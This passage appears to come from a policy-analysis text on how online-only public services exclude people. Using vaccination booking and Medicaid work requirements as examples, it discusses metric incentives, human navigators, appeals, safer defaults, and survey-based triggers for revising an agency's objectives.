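A less visible failure occurs when managers judge staff by how many people they keep online. Suppose the registry's target is the share of bookings made in the app, and all 686 bookings are made there, for a score of 100 percent. If a desk then books 100 people who could not use the app, coverage rises from 69 to 79 percent, but the online share falls to 87 percent (686/786). A clerk under pressure to meet the target may send a 70-year-old home with a leaflet giving the web address, and the log will not record his visit. Judging the office by coverage of the whole district would remove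 this incentive, but unlike the online share, coverage can't be measured without outside data.

### Human help and its limits

Some people can use the online route with in-person help. When Michigan introduced its own Medicaid work requirement, it tried to make the letters and reporting system easy to use and trained local helpers called navigators. In *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements*, the navigators praised the materials and felt prepared. They still expected many people to lose coverage, because enrollees had trouble with internet access, telephones, transport and finding work. A court stopped the rule before the state ended anyone's coverage, so their prediction remains untested.

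Navigators cost money to train and can help only people who find them. They also have to work within the rule as it stands, and they can't create a job or a vaccination slot by filling in a form correctly.

Help from relatives can even hide the difficulty older people have with booking. If a daughter books for her father on her own phone, the log records an ordinary successful booking. The ministry may conclude that older people manage well and close the desk, leaving those without relatives nearby with nowhere to get help. One more question on the form, asking who made each booking, would reveal when someone else had helped.

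### Appeals and safer defaults

An appeal lets a person challenge a decision in her own case, even one that followed the rules exactly. It requires staff with the authority to overturn the system's decision, and it takes time, during which she may be without medicine. Only people who know about a decision can appeal it. An Arkansan who had never heard of the work requirement might not understand why she had lost her insurance, and an adult who cannot open a booking app has no refusal to appeal.

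The Arkansas lawsuit did more than individual appeals could have, because the judge's order protected everyone at once, including people who had never complained. But the order came about ten months after the rule took effect.

Changing the default outcome reduces the harm while people wait. *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* describes a later Arkansas plan that would move people who missed the requirement to a different form of Medicaid instead of ending their coverage. An error would then harm them much less. But the state would also keep paying for people who really had not complied, and supporters of the requirement could fairly object that this weakens the incentive to work.

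### A trigger for changing the objective

A trigger commits the ministry in advance to reconsider its objective, whereas the other safeguards help individuals but leave a faulty objective in place. For example, the ministry could promise to stop expanding the app and review its targets if a household survey finds that fewer than half the adults in any major group have had a dose. Arkansas could have agreed to pause removals once the number exceeded its best estimate of how many people were breaking the rule.

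Measuring coverage accurately is expensive. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes a random sample of about 385 people from each large group, or nearly 4,000 people for ten groups. If only 14 percent respond, as in Arkansas, interviewers have to approach about 27,500 people, and those who answer may not be typical. A smaller survey costs less but will raise more false alarms and miss more real gaps. Surveys are also slow. India's strict booking rule lasted little more than three weeks, so an annual survey would have come too late, while a daily count of people turned away at clinics might have shown the problem within days.

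Officials can also weaken a trigger by changing what they measure. In March 2025, the Social Security Administration published average wait times for callers on hold and for callbacks, but by July it had removed both from its performance website. The agency had five permanent or acting commissioners that fiscal year, and staff told auditors that each leadership chose the figures it thought mattered most to the public. A trigger tied to one of the removed figures would have stopped working when the agency stopped publishing it. This would be harder to do if an outside body, such as a statistics office or an auditor, collected the data, provided that the ministry could not also decide whether to act on the result.
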